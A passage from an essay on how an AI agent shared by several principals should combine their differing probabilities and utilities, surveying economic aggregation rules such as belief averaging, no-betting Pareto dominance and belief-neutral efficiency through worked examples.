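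Their own condition covers only those policies whose outcomes depend on events with agreed probabilities. If every principal is indifferent between two such policies, the group must be indifferent as well. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its prior is a weighted sum of their priors:

$$U_0=\sum_j w_j\,U_j+b,\qquad P_0=\sum_j v_j\,P_j,\qquad \sum_j v_j=1$$

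The formula for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition doesn't involve disputed events. The proof starts from an event $E$ to which every principal gives a probability of one half. Each principal is then indifferent between getting $x$ if $E$ happens and $y$ otherwise, and the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give $E$ a probability of one half. If the set of events is rich enough, it follows that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the principals' probabilities for it.

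The theorem allows zero and negative weights, so for the cake it permits any probability of red: every number can be written as $0.9v+0.1(1-v)$ for some $v$. Further conditions make all the weights positive, which keeps the probability between 10% and 90%. Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, also derive separate averages of beliefs and utilities, but they count a unanimous preference only on beliefs that the group could consider reasonable.

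*Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) derives a rule that compromises between the principals' own priors and a shared social prior. The rule mixes a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities by their own priors with an expected utility by the social prior. With equal weights on Alice and Bob and a social prior of 50% on red, the colour policy scores 27 by their own priors and 15 by the social prior, while halving scores 20 on both. The robot follows the colour policy if the own-prior score gets more than 5/12 of the weight in the mixture. The principals would still have to agree on how much weight to give it.

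### A reform both principals would welcome if it worked

The choice of $p$ never changes what the robot does with the cake. When principals want the same thing, however, the prior can settle the whole decision. Suppose that Alice and Bob's agent can carry out a reform. In state A, each of them gains 30 from it; in state B, each loses 70. Keeping the status quo gives both 0. If $p$ is the probability of state A, the reform is worth

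$$30p-70(1-p)=100p-70$$

to each of them, so it pays only if $p$ is above 70%.

Alice puts 80% on state A and expects a gain of 10 from the reform. Bob puts 55% on it and expects a loss of 15. If both report honestly, their beliefs average 67.5%, which gives the reform an expected value of −2.5, so the status quo stands. Each of them then misses an expected gain of 10 by Alice's prior, or avoids an expected loss of 15 by Bob's.

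Alice wants the reform and Bob doesn't, so the averaged prior overrides no unanimous preference here. It also gives the same answer as frozen weights applied to each principal's own expected utility. With weight $w$ on Alice, the weighted sum is $10w-15(1-w)$, which is positive only if $w$ exceeds 60%. The averaged probability of state A passes 70% at the same belief weight. The thresholds match because, when principals have the same utilities, a weighted sum of their expected utilities is the expected utility under the averaged prior. Mongin's impossibility doesn't arise here, because his two-principal result requires different utilities as well as different priors.

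If Alice and Bob bargained with the status quo as the fallback, Bob would refuse any plan that he expected to leave him worse off, so he could block the reform however confident Alice was. Under averaging, with his belief at 55%, the reform would go ahead if Alice's rose above 85%.

### Linear and geometric averages

The average in the reform example is linear. A geometric average multiplies the principals' probabilities instead, each raised to the power of that principal's weight, and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

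$$P_0(s)\ \propto\ \prod_j P_j(s)^{v_j}$$

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, argues for this version because of how it handles new information. He changes the duel so that one gentleman is reckless, doesn't mind dying, and may also have a superior weapon. Under the linear average of their beliefs, with equal weights throughout, the duel is worth −0.75 to the pair. Both then learn that there is no superior weapon. If the group updates its averaged prior by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new information, the duel becomes worth about 0.08. If it averages the two men's updated beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19. Under linear averaging, the group would therefore plan to fight if it learned there was no superior weapon, but drop the plan once it learned this. Geometric averaging gives about 0.01 by either method.

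Dietrich proves that this consistency singles out one family of rules. The group must add utilities linearly and average beliefs geometrically if it is to update by Bayes' rule, change its preferences continuously with those of its members, and respect unanimous indifference at least when everybody holds the same beliefs. The theorem doesn't hold when there are only two states, so it doesn't cover the cake or the basic reform.

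A shared agent can avoid the inconsistency without geometric averages by taking a linear average once, at set-up, and updating it by Bayes' rule from then on. In Dietrich's duel, one gentleman gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, so updating the linear average turns equal belief weights into weights of 75% and 25%. The group's beliefs move towards those of whoever predicted better, while the weights on utilities do not change.

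Linear averages do badly when principals know different things. Suppose an intruder will attack two firms' shared system through email, a server or a stolen laptop. One firm has ruled out email and gives the server and the laptop 50% each. The other has ruled out the laptop and gives email and the server 50% each. Together they know the attack will come through the server, but the linear average gives it only 50%. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that linear averaging obscures this kind of private information. The geometric average gives the server 100%, because any route that either firm has ruled out gets zero. This is dangerous if a firm has ruled out a route by mistake, because its partner's evidence can then never bring the route back.

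Linear averages have an advantage over geometric ones when the states are divided differently. In the reform example, the geometric average of 80% and 55% is 68.9%, so the status quo still stands. If state B is split by why the reform fails, Alice gives 18% to lack of money and 2% to public opposition, while Bob gives them 5% and 40%, and their probabilities for state A stay the same.

| Prior | Probability of state A | Value of the reform to each principal |
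|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 80% | +10 |
| Bob's | 55% | −15 |
| Linear average, state B whole or split | 67.5% | −2.5 |
| Geometric average, state B whole | 68.9% | −1.1 |
| Geometric average, state B split | 78.3% | +8.3 |

The split reduces the weight of state B because the two principals expect failure for different reasons, and geometric averaging gives less weight to states they disagree about. As a result, the reform now goes ahead. This is a serious weakness in a contract between principals, because whoever drafts the list of states can change the decision. Dietrich replies that linear averages aren't stable in practice either, because people revise their probabilities when they become aware of finer possibilities. That is a fair point about people, but linear averaging adds no instability of its own.

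### Relative utilitarianism and the units of utility

The rule needs weights on utilities as well as a prior, and the weights mean little until the principals agree on units. If Bob multiplies all his reported utilities by ten, an unscaled sum gives him the whole cake, because $0+300$ beats $20+200$. Such rescaling doesn't change the outcome under either of the two bargaining solutions.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an axiomatic case for one particular scale. Each principal's utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The group adds these scaled utilities and takes the plain average of the beliefs:

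$$U_0=\sum_j\frac{U_j-\min U_j}{\max U_j-\min U_j},\qquad P_0=\frac1k\sum_j P_j$$

This is the only rule that satisfies all six of the following axioms. The most distinctive one requires the group to adopt the preference of a principal who at first doesn't care about anything and then comes to prefer one of two policies that the group ranks equally. It applies only if the principal's new beliefs and the group's existing beliefs give the same odds for everything the two policies lead to. Another axiom requires that the group's ranking of a set of policies not depend on the principals' views of redundant policies, which everybody finds exactly as good as something in the set. The other four require continuity, equal treatment, indifference when everybody is indifferent, and that no principal can impose their beliefs on the group.

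Without equal treatment, each principal has one weight for beliefs and another for utilities, and the two can differ. That could suit the firms with the shared security system. They might give the firm with the best intelligence more weight in predicting where attacks will come from, but no more say in whose data to protect first.

Brandl's proof assumes at least three principals and four outcomes, so it doesn't cover the cake example, but the formula can still be applied. Half a cake is worth two thirds to each principal, for a total of 1.33, while giving one of them the whole cake totals 1, so the robot halves the cake. If the robot can also bake Bob's tart when Alice gets the whole cake, that option totals 1.5 and the robot switches to it. Bob's payoff then drops to 15, as it did under the Nash solution but not under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

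The scale also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the principals include a wedding cake that Bob would value at 90, although the robot cannot get one. Half an ordinary cake now counts as only 0.22 for him. Halving the ordinary cake scores 0.89 in total, so the robot gives the whole cake to Alice. Principals who adopt relative utilitarianism therefore need to settle the list of outcomes before they report utilities.

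### Who sets the prior

Most of these theorems derive the group's beliefs and its utility weights from the same condition. Pivato and Tchouante object that what to believe is a question of evidence, while how to weigh people's interests is a question of ethics. They separate the two by looking at events, such as the result of a roulette spin, whose probabilities people nearly agree on however much their other beliefs differ. If the group has to respect unanimous preferences only over gambles on such events, its utility must still be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, but its prior can be anything. The principals could then take the prior from the agent's own forecasts or from an outside body without giving up Harsanyi's weights.

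Averaging the principals' beliefs lets everybody contribute, and anybody can check the arithmetic. But an average can't properly combine separate pieces of evidence held by different principals. Suppose Alice and Bob both started at 50% on state A, then each saw independent evidence that raised their belief to 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they multiply the odds by sixteen and justify a belief of about 94%. Both the linear and the geometric average stay at 80%.

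The agent may have evidence that neither principal has seen. In the reform example with beliefs of 80% and 55%, a forecast of 75% from the agent would make the reform worth 5, so it would go ahead against Bob's judgement. A second condition of Pivato and Tchouante requires the group to respect unanimous preferences between policies with two possible outcomes, when everybody ranks those outcomes the same way. If each principal has a single prior, the group's prior must then be a weighted average of theirs, so the agent couldn't use a forecast of 40% or 90%. That restriction seems right only if the agent knows nothing more than Alice and Bob do.

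Using the agent's forecast also gives whoever trains the agent, or supplies its data, influence over every decision that depends on the prior. The principals could limit this influence by scoring the agent's forecasts on events whose outcomes are already known, and by specifying in the contract which version of the model makes the forecasts. If an outside body supplies the prior instead, the dispute shifts to who appoints that body. The choice of forecaster matters most in cases like the reform, where Alice and Bob have the same interests and therefore the strongest reason to accept whichever forecaster is most accurate.

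### What it costs to reach agreement

Alice and Bob might do better to investigate the true state than to average their priors. If they learned it before deciding, they would carry out the reform only in state A. That plan is worth $0.8\times30=24$ to each of them by Alice's prior and 16.5 by Bob's. Under the averaged prior, they would keep the status quo, which is worth 0, so both should be willing to give up as much as 16.5 to learn the true state.

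Talking is cheaper than investigating, but it may not be cheap. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how many messages rational agents may need before their estimates agree. He has people and AI systems in mind, but the mathematics covers any group of principals. They count as agreeing when their estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Earlier work by Scott Aaronson showed that two agents who share a prior need at most on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many possible states of the world there are. Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound for two agents and one question is

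$$O\!\left(D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states and $O$ means that the cost grows no faster than this, up to a constant.

The term $D$ comes from the first stage of the procedure. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates, and as long as they disagree, some announcement will rule out states that an agent had considered possible. In the worst case, this continues until their information is so detailed that a single prior fits all the agents' updated beliefs. They then adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's agents would. $D$ is 2 for the cake and more than a billion for a security system whose state depends on 30 yes-or-no facts. Nayebi finds that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face additional exponential slowdowns.

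These are upper limits, and real negotiators may need far fewer messages. The lower bound in an early version of the paper doesn't grow with $D$. Some problems require at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits for $N$ agents and $M$ questions, even if the agents share a prior from the start. Going from two principals to ten multiplies that minimum by 25. A large consortium would therefore be better off discussing only the few probabilities that could change a decision, such as whether state A is more than 70% likely, and averaging the rest.

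The procedure also requires each agent to know at the outset what the others can observe, though not what they have seen. Two firms that share a security system could perhaps tell each other what their sensors cover. States usually keep that kind of information secret from their rivals.

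## Rules that need no agreed probabilities, from 2005

Alice and Bob may never agree on whose forecast the robot should use, or on how to average their two forecasts. Some economists therefore stopped looking for one set of probabilities and looked instead for agreements that deserve respect whoever turns out to be right. They began with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one option to another, an impartial observer should too. Mongin (2015) argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that this principle is much too broad. He wrote the essay in 1997, and it circulated as a working paper from 2005.

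### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them want the bridge because they expect it to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end a way of life they dislike. The rest want it because they expect so little extra traffic that their traditions will survive, and life will be slightly more convenient. Mongin holds that the organisation shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to fund the bridge.

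He argues that an observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a preference alone isn't a reason, since people can prefer something as a matter of taste. The observer must therefore rely on the people's own reasons, which conflict in this case, and the Pareto principle gives no way to choose between them. So the unanimous vote leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

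Cases like this are easy to construct. If two people disagree about which of two events is likelier and which of two outcomes is better, both will approve a plan that gives each of them their favourite outcome in the event they think likelier. Mongin shows that if the set of events is rich enough, any difference in priors produces infinitely many such agreements, as long as the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

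The reform that both politicians voted for shows the harm. Suppose Alice and Bob take the politicians' places, with Alice 80% sure of state A and Bob 80% sure of state B.

| | State A | State B | Expected gain by own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +30 | −70 | +10 |
| Bob | −70 | +30 | +10 |
| Total | −40 | −40 | |

Both sign, although the total is −40 in either state and they know this beforehand.

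Mongin extends his criticism to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. Some people want only the first effect and others want only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin calls this agreement spurious as well. That seems less convincing, because both groups will get the combination of effects they chose, and nobody will have been mistaken.

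Later economists mostly kept to disagreements about facts. Gilboa and Schmeidler, two of the three economists behind the duel example, returned to the problem with Larry Samuelson in 2014. Their paper, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compares two trades that have the same equations. In one, two people each own an apple and a banana, and they swap because one likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other the reverse. In the other, two people bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because one thinks this has a probability of two thirds and the other one third. Both fruit traders end up with what they like, but the oil traders' probabilities can't both be right, and one of them will lose a dollar.

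Gilboa and colleagues find it coherent but unhelpful to treat probabilities and utilities as only mathematical devices for describing choices, a view on which the two trades don't really differ. Someone who may retire to Greenland in twenty years can sensibly ask an expert how warm it will be by then, but no expert could correct their taste for snow. All the rules below rely on this distinction between beliefs and tastes. They leave the principals' utilities alone and treat their priors as possibly wrong.

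### No-betting Pareto dominance

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle and add a condition to it. Call a principal *involved* if they care which of two policies the agent follows in at least one state. Policy $\pi$ *no-betting Pareto dominates* policy $\pi'$ if every involved principal $j$ prefers it by their own prior,

$$E_j[U_j;\pi]>E_j[U_j;\pi'],$$

and if there is also some single probability distribution $p$, the same for everybody, by which every involved principal would still prefer it:

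$$E_p[U_j;\pi]>E_p[U_j;\pi'].$$

Nobody has to believe $p$. It only has to exist, as proof that the agreement doesn't depend on the disagreement.

Compared with halving, the colour policy meets the first condition, because both principals value it at 27 and halving at 20. It fails the second, because no single probability of red would make both prefer it. The opposed reform fails the second condition for the same reason, since Alice favours it only if state A is more than 70% likely and Bob only if state A is less than 30% likely.

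A quicker way to check this is to add up Alice's and Bob's utilities for each colour. Whether the cake is red or green, the colour policy gives them 30 in total and halving gives them 40. If some shared probability made both of them better off under the colour policy, their expected total would also be higher. That is impossible, because the total is lower for both colours.

A theorem of Gilboa and colleagues generalises this. The required $p$ exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the principals, there is at least one state in which the weighted sum of utilities is higher under the new policy. Their proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a principal, and the first player wins whatever that principal gains from the change. For the cake, the winnings are:

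| | The other player picks Alice | The other player picks Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +10 | −20 |
| Green | −20 | +10 |

A shared probability is a way for the first player to randomise between colours that wins on average against each of Alice and Bob. None exists here, because if the other player tosses a fair coin to choose between Alice and Bob, the first player loses 5 on average with either colour. Conversely, by the minimax theorem, whenever no shared probability exists, the other player can randomise between the principals so that the first player can't win on average with either colour.

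Comparing 30 with 40 doesn't require a common scale for Alice's and Bob's utilities, because one set of weights under which the new policy is worse in every state is enough to rule out $p$. If Bob multiplied all his utilities by ten, dividing his weight by ten would give the same result.

The added condition uses the principals' utilities but not their priors. Each principal's willingness to sign shows that the policy is better by their own prior, and *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proves that a computer can search quickly for a suitable $p$. Gilboa and colleagues also point out that definitions that rely on reported beliefs are harder to check and may be open to manipulation.

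Gilboa and colleagues add a reason for the principals themselves to worry about agreements for which no $p$ exists. Suppose a bookmaker knows two people's utility functions and sees them make such an agreement to trade money. They show that the bookmaker, even without knowing the two people's probabilities, can design a bet that both would accept when starting with no risk, and can charge a fee for arranging it.

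### Belief-neutral efficiency

The argument for the colour policy fails under no-betting dominance, but the criterion leaves the colour policy and halving unranked. Halving can't dominate because both principals prefer the colour policy by their own priors. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) seek a stronger result in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*.

They start from a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Bob thought the probability was only 10%. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to make $0.9\times50-0.1\times100=35$ dollars, but the bet was certain to destroy the pillow and leave them $50 poorer between them.

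Brunnermeier and colleagues count every weighted average of the principals' priors as reasonable. For the cake, this means any probability of red from 10% to 90%. They then offer two criteria.

- *Belief-neutral superiority* uses a weighted sum of utilities with weights fixed in advance. One policy is superior to another if its expected sum is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one.
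- *Belief-neutral efficiency* needs no weights. A policy is belief-neutral efficient if, under every reasonable belief, no alternative would be better for one principal and no worse for the others. It is belief-neutral inefficient if there is such an alternative under every reasonable belief, even if the alternative changes from one belief to the next.

The pillow bet is inefficient by this definition. Under Joe's belief, it amounts to an expected payment of $80 from Bob to Joe plus a ruined pillow, and both would do better if Bob paid Joe $80 instead. Under Bob's belief, the payment goes the other way.

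With equal weights, halving ranks above the colour policy because its total is 40 against 30, whatever the colour. This ranking holds as long as Alice's weight is between about 29% and 71%. If her weight is 75%, the colour policy scores 21 against halving's 20 when the probability of red is 90%, but only 9 against 20 when it is 10%, so the two policies can no longer be ranked.

The version without weights also rules out the colour policy, because under every reasonable belief some lottery between halving the cake and giving all of it to Alice or Bob is better for both. Halving is efficient under every such belief, but so are always giving Alice the whole cake and giving it to her if it is red but halving it if it is green. The colour policy is the only one of the five corner policies Alice and Bob could bargain over that this criterion rules out, so the criterion removes the bet without settling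 how much each principal should get.

At an 80% probability of state A, the opposed reform is worth 10 to Alice and −50 to Bob. Alice would be 10 worse off under the status quo, so keeping it is better for both only if Bob compensates her. If he can, the reform is belief-neutral inefficient. If he can't, the reform is neither efficient nor inefficient, although the equal-weight criterion still ranks it below the status quo.

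Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring what people want by their own priors is paternalistic. They confine their criterion to groups. It doesn't apply to a single investor who puts all her money into one company, since nobody else's belief conflicts with hers. They justify the paternalism by assuming the planner knows that some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but not whose. That assumption doesn't fit every shared agent. Critch and Russell's principals have heard each other out and still disagree because their priors differ, a source of disagreement that Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside. Alice could fairly object that nobody has shown her to be biased. She would find it harder to dismiss the comparison of 30 against 40, which holds even if her 90% is exactly right.

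### When each principal has a range of priors

A company asked for the probability of an attack may honestly answer "somewhere between 40% and 95%". *Robust Social Decisions* (Eric Danan and colleagues, 2016) allows for such answers. Each principal has a set of priors and firmly prefers one policy to another only if the first is better under every prior in the set. The group also has a set of priors and must share any firm preference that all the principals hold.

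If the principals' interests differ enough, as they do over the cake, every prior in the group's set must then also be in the set of every principal with a positive weight. As in Mongin's result for single priors, the group must trade Alice's interests against Bob's at the same rate for both colours, and it can do this only by using a probability that both of them consider possible.

Suppose Alice puts the probability of red between 40% and 95%, and Bob puts it between 5% and 60%. The group can use any probability from 40% to 60%. With equal weights, it firmly prefers halving, which has a total value of 40, to the colour policy, which has a total value of 30. This doesn't override a unanimous preference, because Alice's value for the colour policy now runs from 12 to 28.5, so she no longer firmly prefers it to a guaranteed 20.

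The rule settles the cake example when the principals are unsure, but it is much less helpful when their opinions are firm. Alice firmly prefers the colour policy only if her whole range is above two thirds, and Bob only if his is below one third. When both do, their ranges don't overlap, so one of them must get zero weight, which brings back dictatorship.

For such cases, Danan and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which requires the group to respect unanimity only when the principals also rank the outcomes in the same way. The group's priors can then lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest that any principal holds. The reform that would help both principals in state A and hurt both in state B is worthwhile if state A is more than 70% likely. If Alice puts the probability of state A at 75% to 85% and Bob puts it at 72% to 80%, the group has to adopt the reform. If Bob instead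 puts it at 50% to 60%, the group may have no firm view.

Principals with a range of priors may also be cautious and value each policy at its worst expected utility within the range, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If Alice's range for red is 60% to 95%, she values the colour policy at 18 and rejects it, although most of her range favours it. Such caution makes bets rarer, but it still doesn't give them a shared justification. Two cautious people with the same range could both prefer the colour policy only if every probability in that range were above two thirds and also below one third, which is impossible.

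Lawrence Blume and others proposed a more cautious criterion, which Gilboa and colleagues describe as valuing each option by the lowest expected utility that anyone gets under any of the beliefs considered. If those beliefs put the probability of red anywhere from 10% to 90%, the colour policy scores 3 and halving scores 20. Every policy gets a number, so any two can be ranked. But the most pessimistic belief can determine the choice, and the principals have to put their utilities on a common scale.

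| Rule | Probabilities it uses | Colour policy against halving | Opposed reform against status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting Pareto dominance | Each principal's own, plus any one shared distribution | Unranked | Unranked |
| Belief-neutral superiority, equal weights | Every average of the priors | Halving is superior | Status quo is superior |
| Belief-neutral efficiency | Every average of the priors | Halving is efficient, colour policy inefficient | Status quo is efficient; reform is inefficient only if compensation is possible |
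| Sets of priors, equal weights, overlapping ranges | Priors that every principal considers possible | Halving is preferred | Status quo is preferred |

### Unranked pairs and the default

Economists continue to study groups that decline to rank some options, for instance in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026). A committee that withholds judgement can adjourn without deciding, but the robot must follow some policy, even if that policy is to leave the cake alone.

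When a rule leaves two policies unranked, the default stays in place. Whether Alice and Bob's draft contract has the robot halve the cake or follow the colour policy, no-betting dominance gives no support for switching to the other, so whoever writes the draft has a good deal of power.

Belief-neutral rules also leave some cases undecided. Brunnermeier and colleagues alter their story so that Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and cutting open a poisonous pillow brings a benefit of $100 instead of a $50 cost. By Joe's belief, the pair loses $35 on average from the bet, and by Bob's, they gain $85. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise choosing a belief-neutral efficient option if there is one, avoiding inefficient ones, and otherwise not intervening. When two people want to bet, not intervening means letting the bet go ahead, but for a shared agent, somebody has to specify in advance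 what it means.

Gilboa and colleagues designed no-betting dominance to judge voluntary deals. They write that a country deciding on nuclear power or war must decide for everybody at once, and for such decisions they point to the averaged beliefs and utilities of the 2004 work. A shared agent's everyday choices also apply to all the principals at once, so it needs a rule that ranks every option. The principals could still use the no-betting condition to vet amendments to their contract.

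When it is used for that purpose, small steps can add up to a bet. Gayer and colleagues prove that no-betting dominance isn't transitive. A second policy can dominate the first, and a third can dominate the second, without the third dominating the first. The cake example shows how this can happen if the robot can find extra cake. The robot starts by giving Alice and Bob 20 each, whatever the colour.

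| Policy | Red: Alice, Bob | Green: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| After the first amendment | 30, 21 | 0, 21 |
| After the second amendment | 31, 1 | 1, 31 |

Judging by their own priors, both principals favor each amendment. A high probability of red would justify the first to both, because Bob gains from it whatever the outcome, and a high probability of green would justify the second. No shared probability justifies adopting both amendments, which together reduce the principals' total from 40 to 32.

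Gayer and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the parties start with no risk and every step only redistributes what is already there, as when they divide a single cake. A shared agent that creates new value doesn't meet the second condition, so its principals should compare each amended contract with the original as well as with the last version.

### Insurance and joint ventures

A rule against betting might also stop people from sharing risks. An insurance contract pays one party if the house burns down and the other if it doesn't, and the two may well disagree about the chance of fire.

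No-betting dominance was designed to allow this. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Agnes has an idea for a company and is 90% sure that it will succeed, but she doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. Barry, an investor who is indifferent to risk, puts the chance at 30%. He supplies the million in return for half the profit, so he stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million. The deal is worthwhile for him at any probability of success above about 18%. Agnes gains if the company succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. A shared probability of 50% would justify the deal to both, so the rule allows it despite their large disagreement.

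Gayer and colleagues also define a stricter rule, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires every principal involved to gain under every principal's prior. Agnes and Barry's deal passes this too, since both gain at 30% and at 90%. In the paper's next example, an entrepreneur named Ada will have to work 16 hours a day for three years. No-betting dominance allows her deal, but unanimity Pareto dominance doesn't, because the work is worth it to Ada at her 90% but not at her investor's 30%, so he would be profiting from what he regards as her mistake.

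For two firms considering a shared agent, the stricter rule is a fair test of good faith, because it excludes contracts that one side thinks are bad for the other. It also blocks many useful ventures, and a single extreme prior can block nearly anything. Gayer and colleagues prefer the milder rule for regulating markets. They imagine a regulator requiring pension funds and banks to show one probability at which nobody loses from their deal. Principals could do the same for a proposed policy, though the regulator would first have to decide which utility functions to accept.

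### Which shared probabilities should count

Placing no limits on the shared probabilities creates a loophole. Suppose Alice and Bob add a third state to their contract, in which the colour policy makes both of them extremely happy. Neither thinks it could happen, but a shared distribution that gives it enough weight would make both prefer the colour policy, which would then dominate halving. Gilboa and colleagues point out this weakness themselves and conclude that the list of states must be chosen carefully. As with the geometric average, whoever drafts the list can change the result.

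Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid the loophole because averages of the principals' priors give no weight to a state they have all ruled out. Gilboa and colleagues answer that if two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and both may be. Their example is a choice that is good for Amy if state 1 is more likely than state 3, and good for Bruce if state 2 is more likely than state 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
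|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's prior | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Bruce's prior | 30% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| A shared distribution that suits both | 32.5% | 37.5% | 30% |

Both accept under their own priors. No average of those priors would lead both to accept, because under each one, state 3 is at least as likely as state 2. Yet the distribution in the last row is close to what each of them believes, so excluding it seems rash.

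Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a compromise in which the shared distribution may be anything that matches the principals' probabilities wherever they already agree. In his example, Alice and Bob bet on what a pillow is filled with. Alice is 80% sure it is polyester, and Bob is 80% sure it is ordinary feathers. Both think there is a 10% chance it is a valuable limited edition filled with goose down, in which case they will sell it and gain $30 each. Otherwise they will cut it open, and the loser will pay the winner $10 and also pay $90 for the pillow. Each therefore expects to gain a dollar.

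If the shared probability of goose down could be 70%, the bet would pass the no-betting test. Under Qu's rule the probability must stay at 10%, and the bet fails because the pair loses $90 nine times out of ten. The rule also closes the loophole of the blissful third state, since both principals assign that state zero probability. Qu argues that the criteria of Brunnermeier and colleagues and of Gayer and colleagues forbid too many trades. His rule is more permissive, but it is harder to apply than no-betting dominance because somebody has to find out what the principals believe.

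### Complementary ignorance

Mongin considered limiting the Pareto principle to cases in which people agree on both what is likely and what is good, but showed that even this limited version is too broad. Later writers call the problem *complementary ignorance*, in which each person holds part of the evidence and all of them draw the same wrong conclusion from their own part.

He imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then states the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the total one, so they give "even" a probability of 10%. Someone who drew a black ball gives it 90%.

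If both say 10%, both must have drawn white balls, so the total is certainly even. An observer who knows how the draw works should therefore conclude the opposite of what both people believe.

Suppose they share a robot that can follow a policy which gives each of them 10 if the total is odd and takes 50 from each of them if it is even. Both expect to gain $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$. Their values and stated probabilities agree, so the policy is better by each principal's own prior, by the other's, by a shared probability and by every average. It therefore passes every test in this section, even though the total is certain to be even and each of them will lose 50.

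Letting them talk solves the problem. Once each hears the other's 10%, both realise that there are two white balls and change their answer to 100%. Alice might work it out just from Bob's willingness to sign. Mongin suspects that harder cases need many rounds of exchange. The danger is greatest when the agent collects a sealed probability from each principal and applies a rule mechanically, because nobody has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent that instead asked the principals what they had seen could work out the answer at once, if they told the truth.

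## Weights that follow predictive success, 2017 and 2018, and the cost of freezing them

The belief-free rules do not support the colour policy, because no shared probability makes it better for both Alice and Bob. In 2017, Critch instead let each principal judge by their own prior and required ex ante Pareto optimality. He proved that, as observations come in, the agent must then give more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted them better. He and Russell restated the theorem the same year.

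### Each principal's view of the task

Both papers describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. Each principal has their own version. Alice's contains the states she considers possible, her utility function, and her probabilities for how the world starts, how actions change it and what the agent will observe in each state. Bob's can differ on all of these, and the two versions need only share the actions open to the agent, the observations it can receive and the number of steps. Two firms could therefore share an agent even if one would attribute an alarm to an intruder and the other to a faulty sensor.

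If the agent follows policy $\pi$ for $n$ steps, principal $j$ gives a course of states $s$, observations $o$ and actions $a$ the probability

$$P_j(s,o,a;\pi)=P_j(s_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_j(o_i\mid s_i)\,\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\,P_j(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the history of observations up to step $i$ and actions before it, and the last factor drops out at the final step. The factor $\pi(a_i\mid h_i)$ is the same for everybody, since the principals all know the policy. They disagree only about the other factors.

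### From a weighted sum to a hidden coin

As in Nash's theory, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, because the agent can choose randomly between policies at the start. With two principals, the set is a polygon. Any point on its efficient edge is the furthest point in some direction, so every efficient policy maximises $w_A E_A[U_A;\pi]+w_B E_B[U_B;\pi]$ for some non-negative weights.

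The converse holds if both weights are positive, but it can fail if one is zero. If Bob's weight is zero, his utility doesn't affect the sum, so a policy can maximise the sum while leaving him needlessly worse off. Desai and colleagues avoid this problem by using a weaker definition, under which a policy is efficient unless another is better for both principals.

The weighted sum can be written as the expected utility of one imaginary decision-maker. Suppose a coin lands on "Alice" with probability $w_A$ and on "Bob" with probability $w_B$ before anything else happens, and the agent never sees the result. If it lands on "Alice", the world behaves as she believes and her utility function scores the outcome. If it lands on "Bob", his beliefs and utility function apply instead. The agent's expected score equals the weighted sum above, so an efficient policy for the two principals is an optimal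 policy for this single problem.

Critch calls the coin a fiction, and nobody has to believe in it. It links facts to values in a way he says people often regard as a type error, by supposing that either Alice is right about the world and her wishes ought to prevail, or Bob is right and his should. Critch speculates that someone who reasoned roughly like this might experience the change in priorities as finding the answer to a moral question. Two firms writing a contract need the coin only for bookkeeping.

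### The recursion

As observations arrive, the imaginary decision-maker revises the probability of each side of the coin by Bayes' rule. After history $h_i$, the probability that the coin landed on principal $j$ is proportional to

$$w_j\,P_j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)$$

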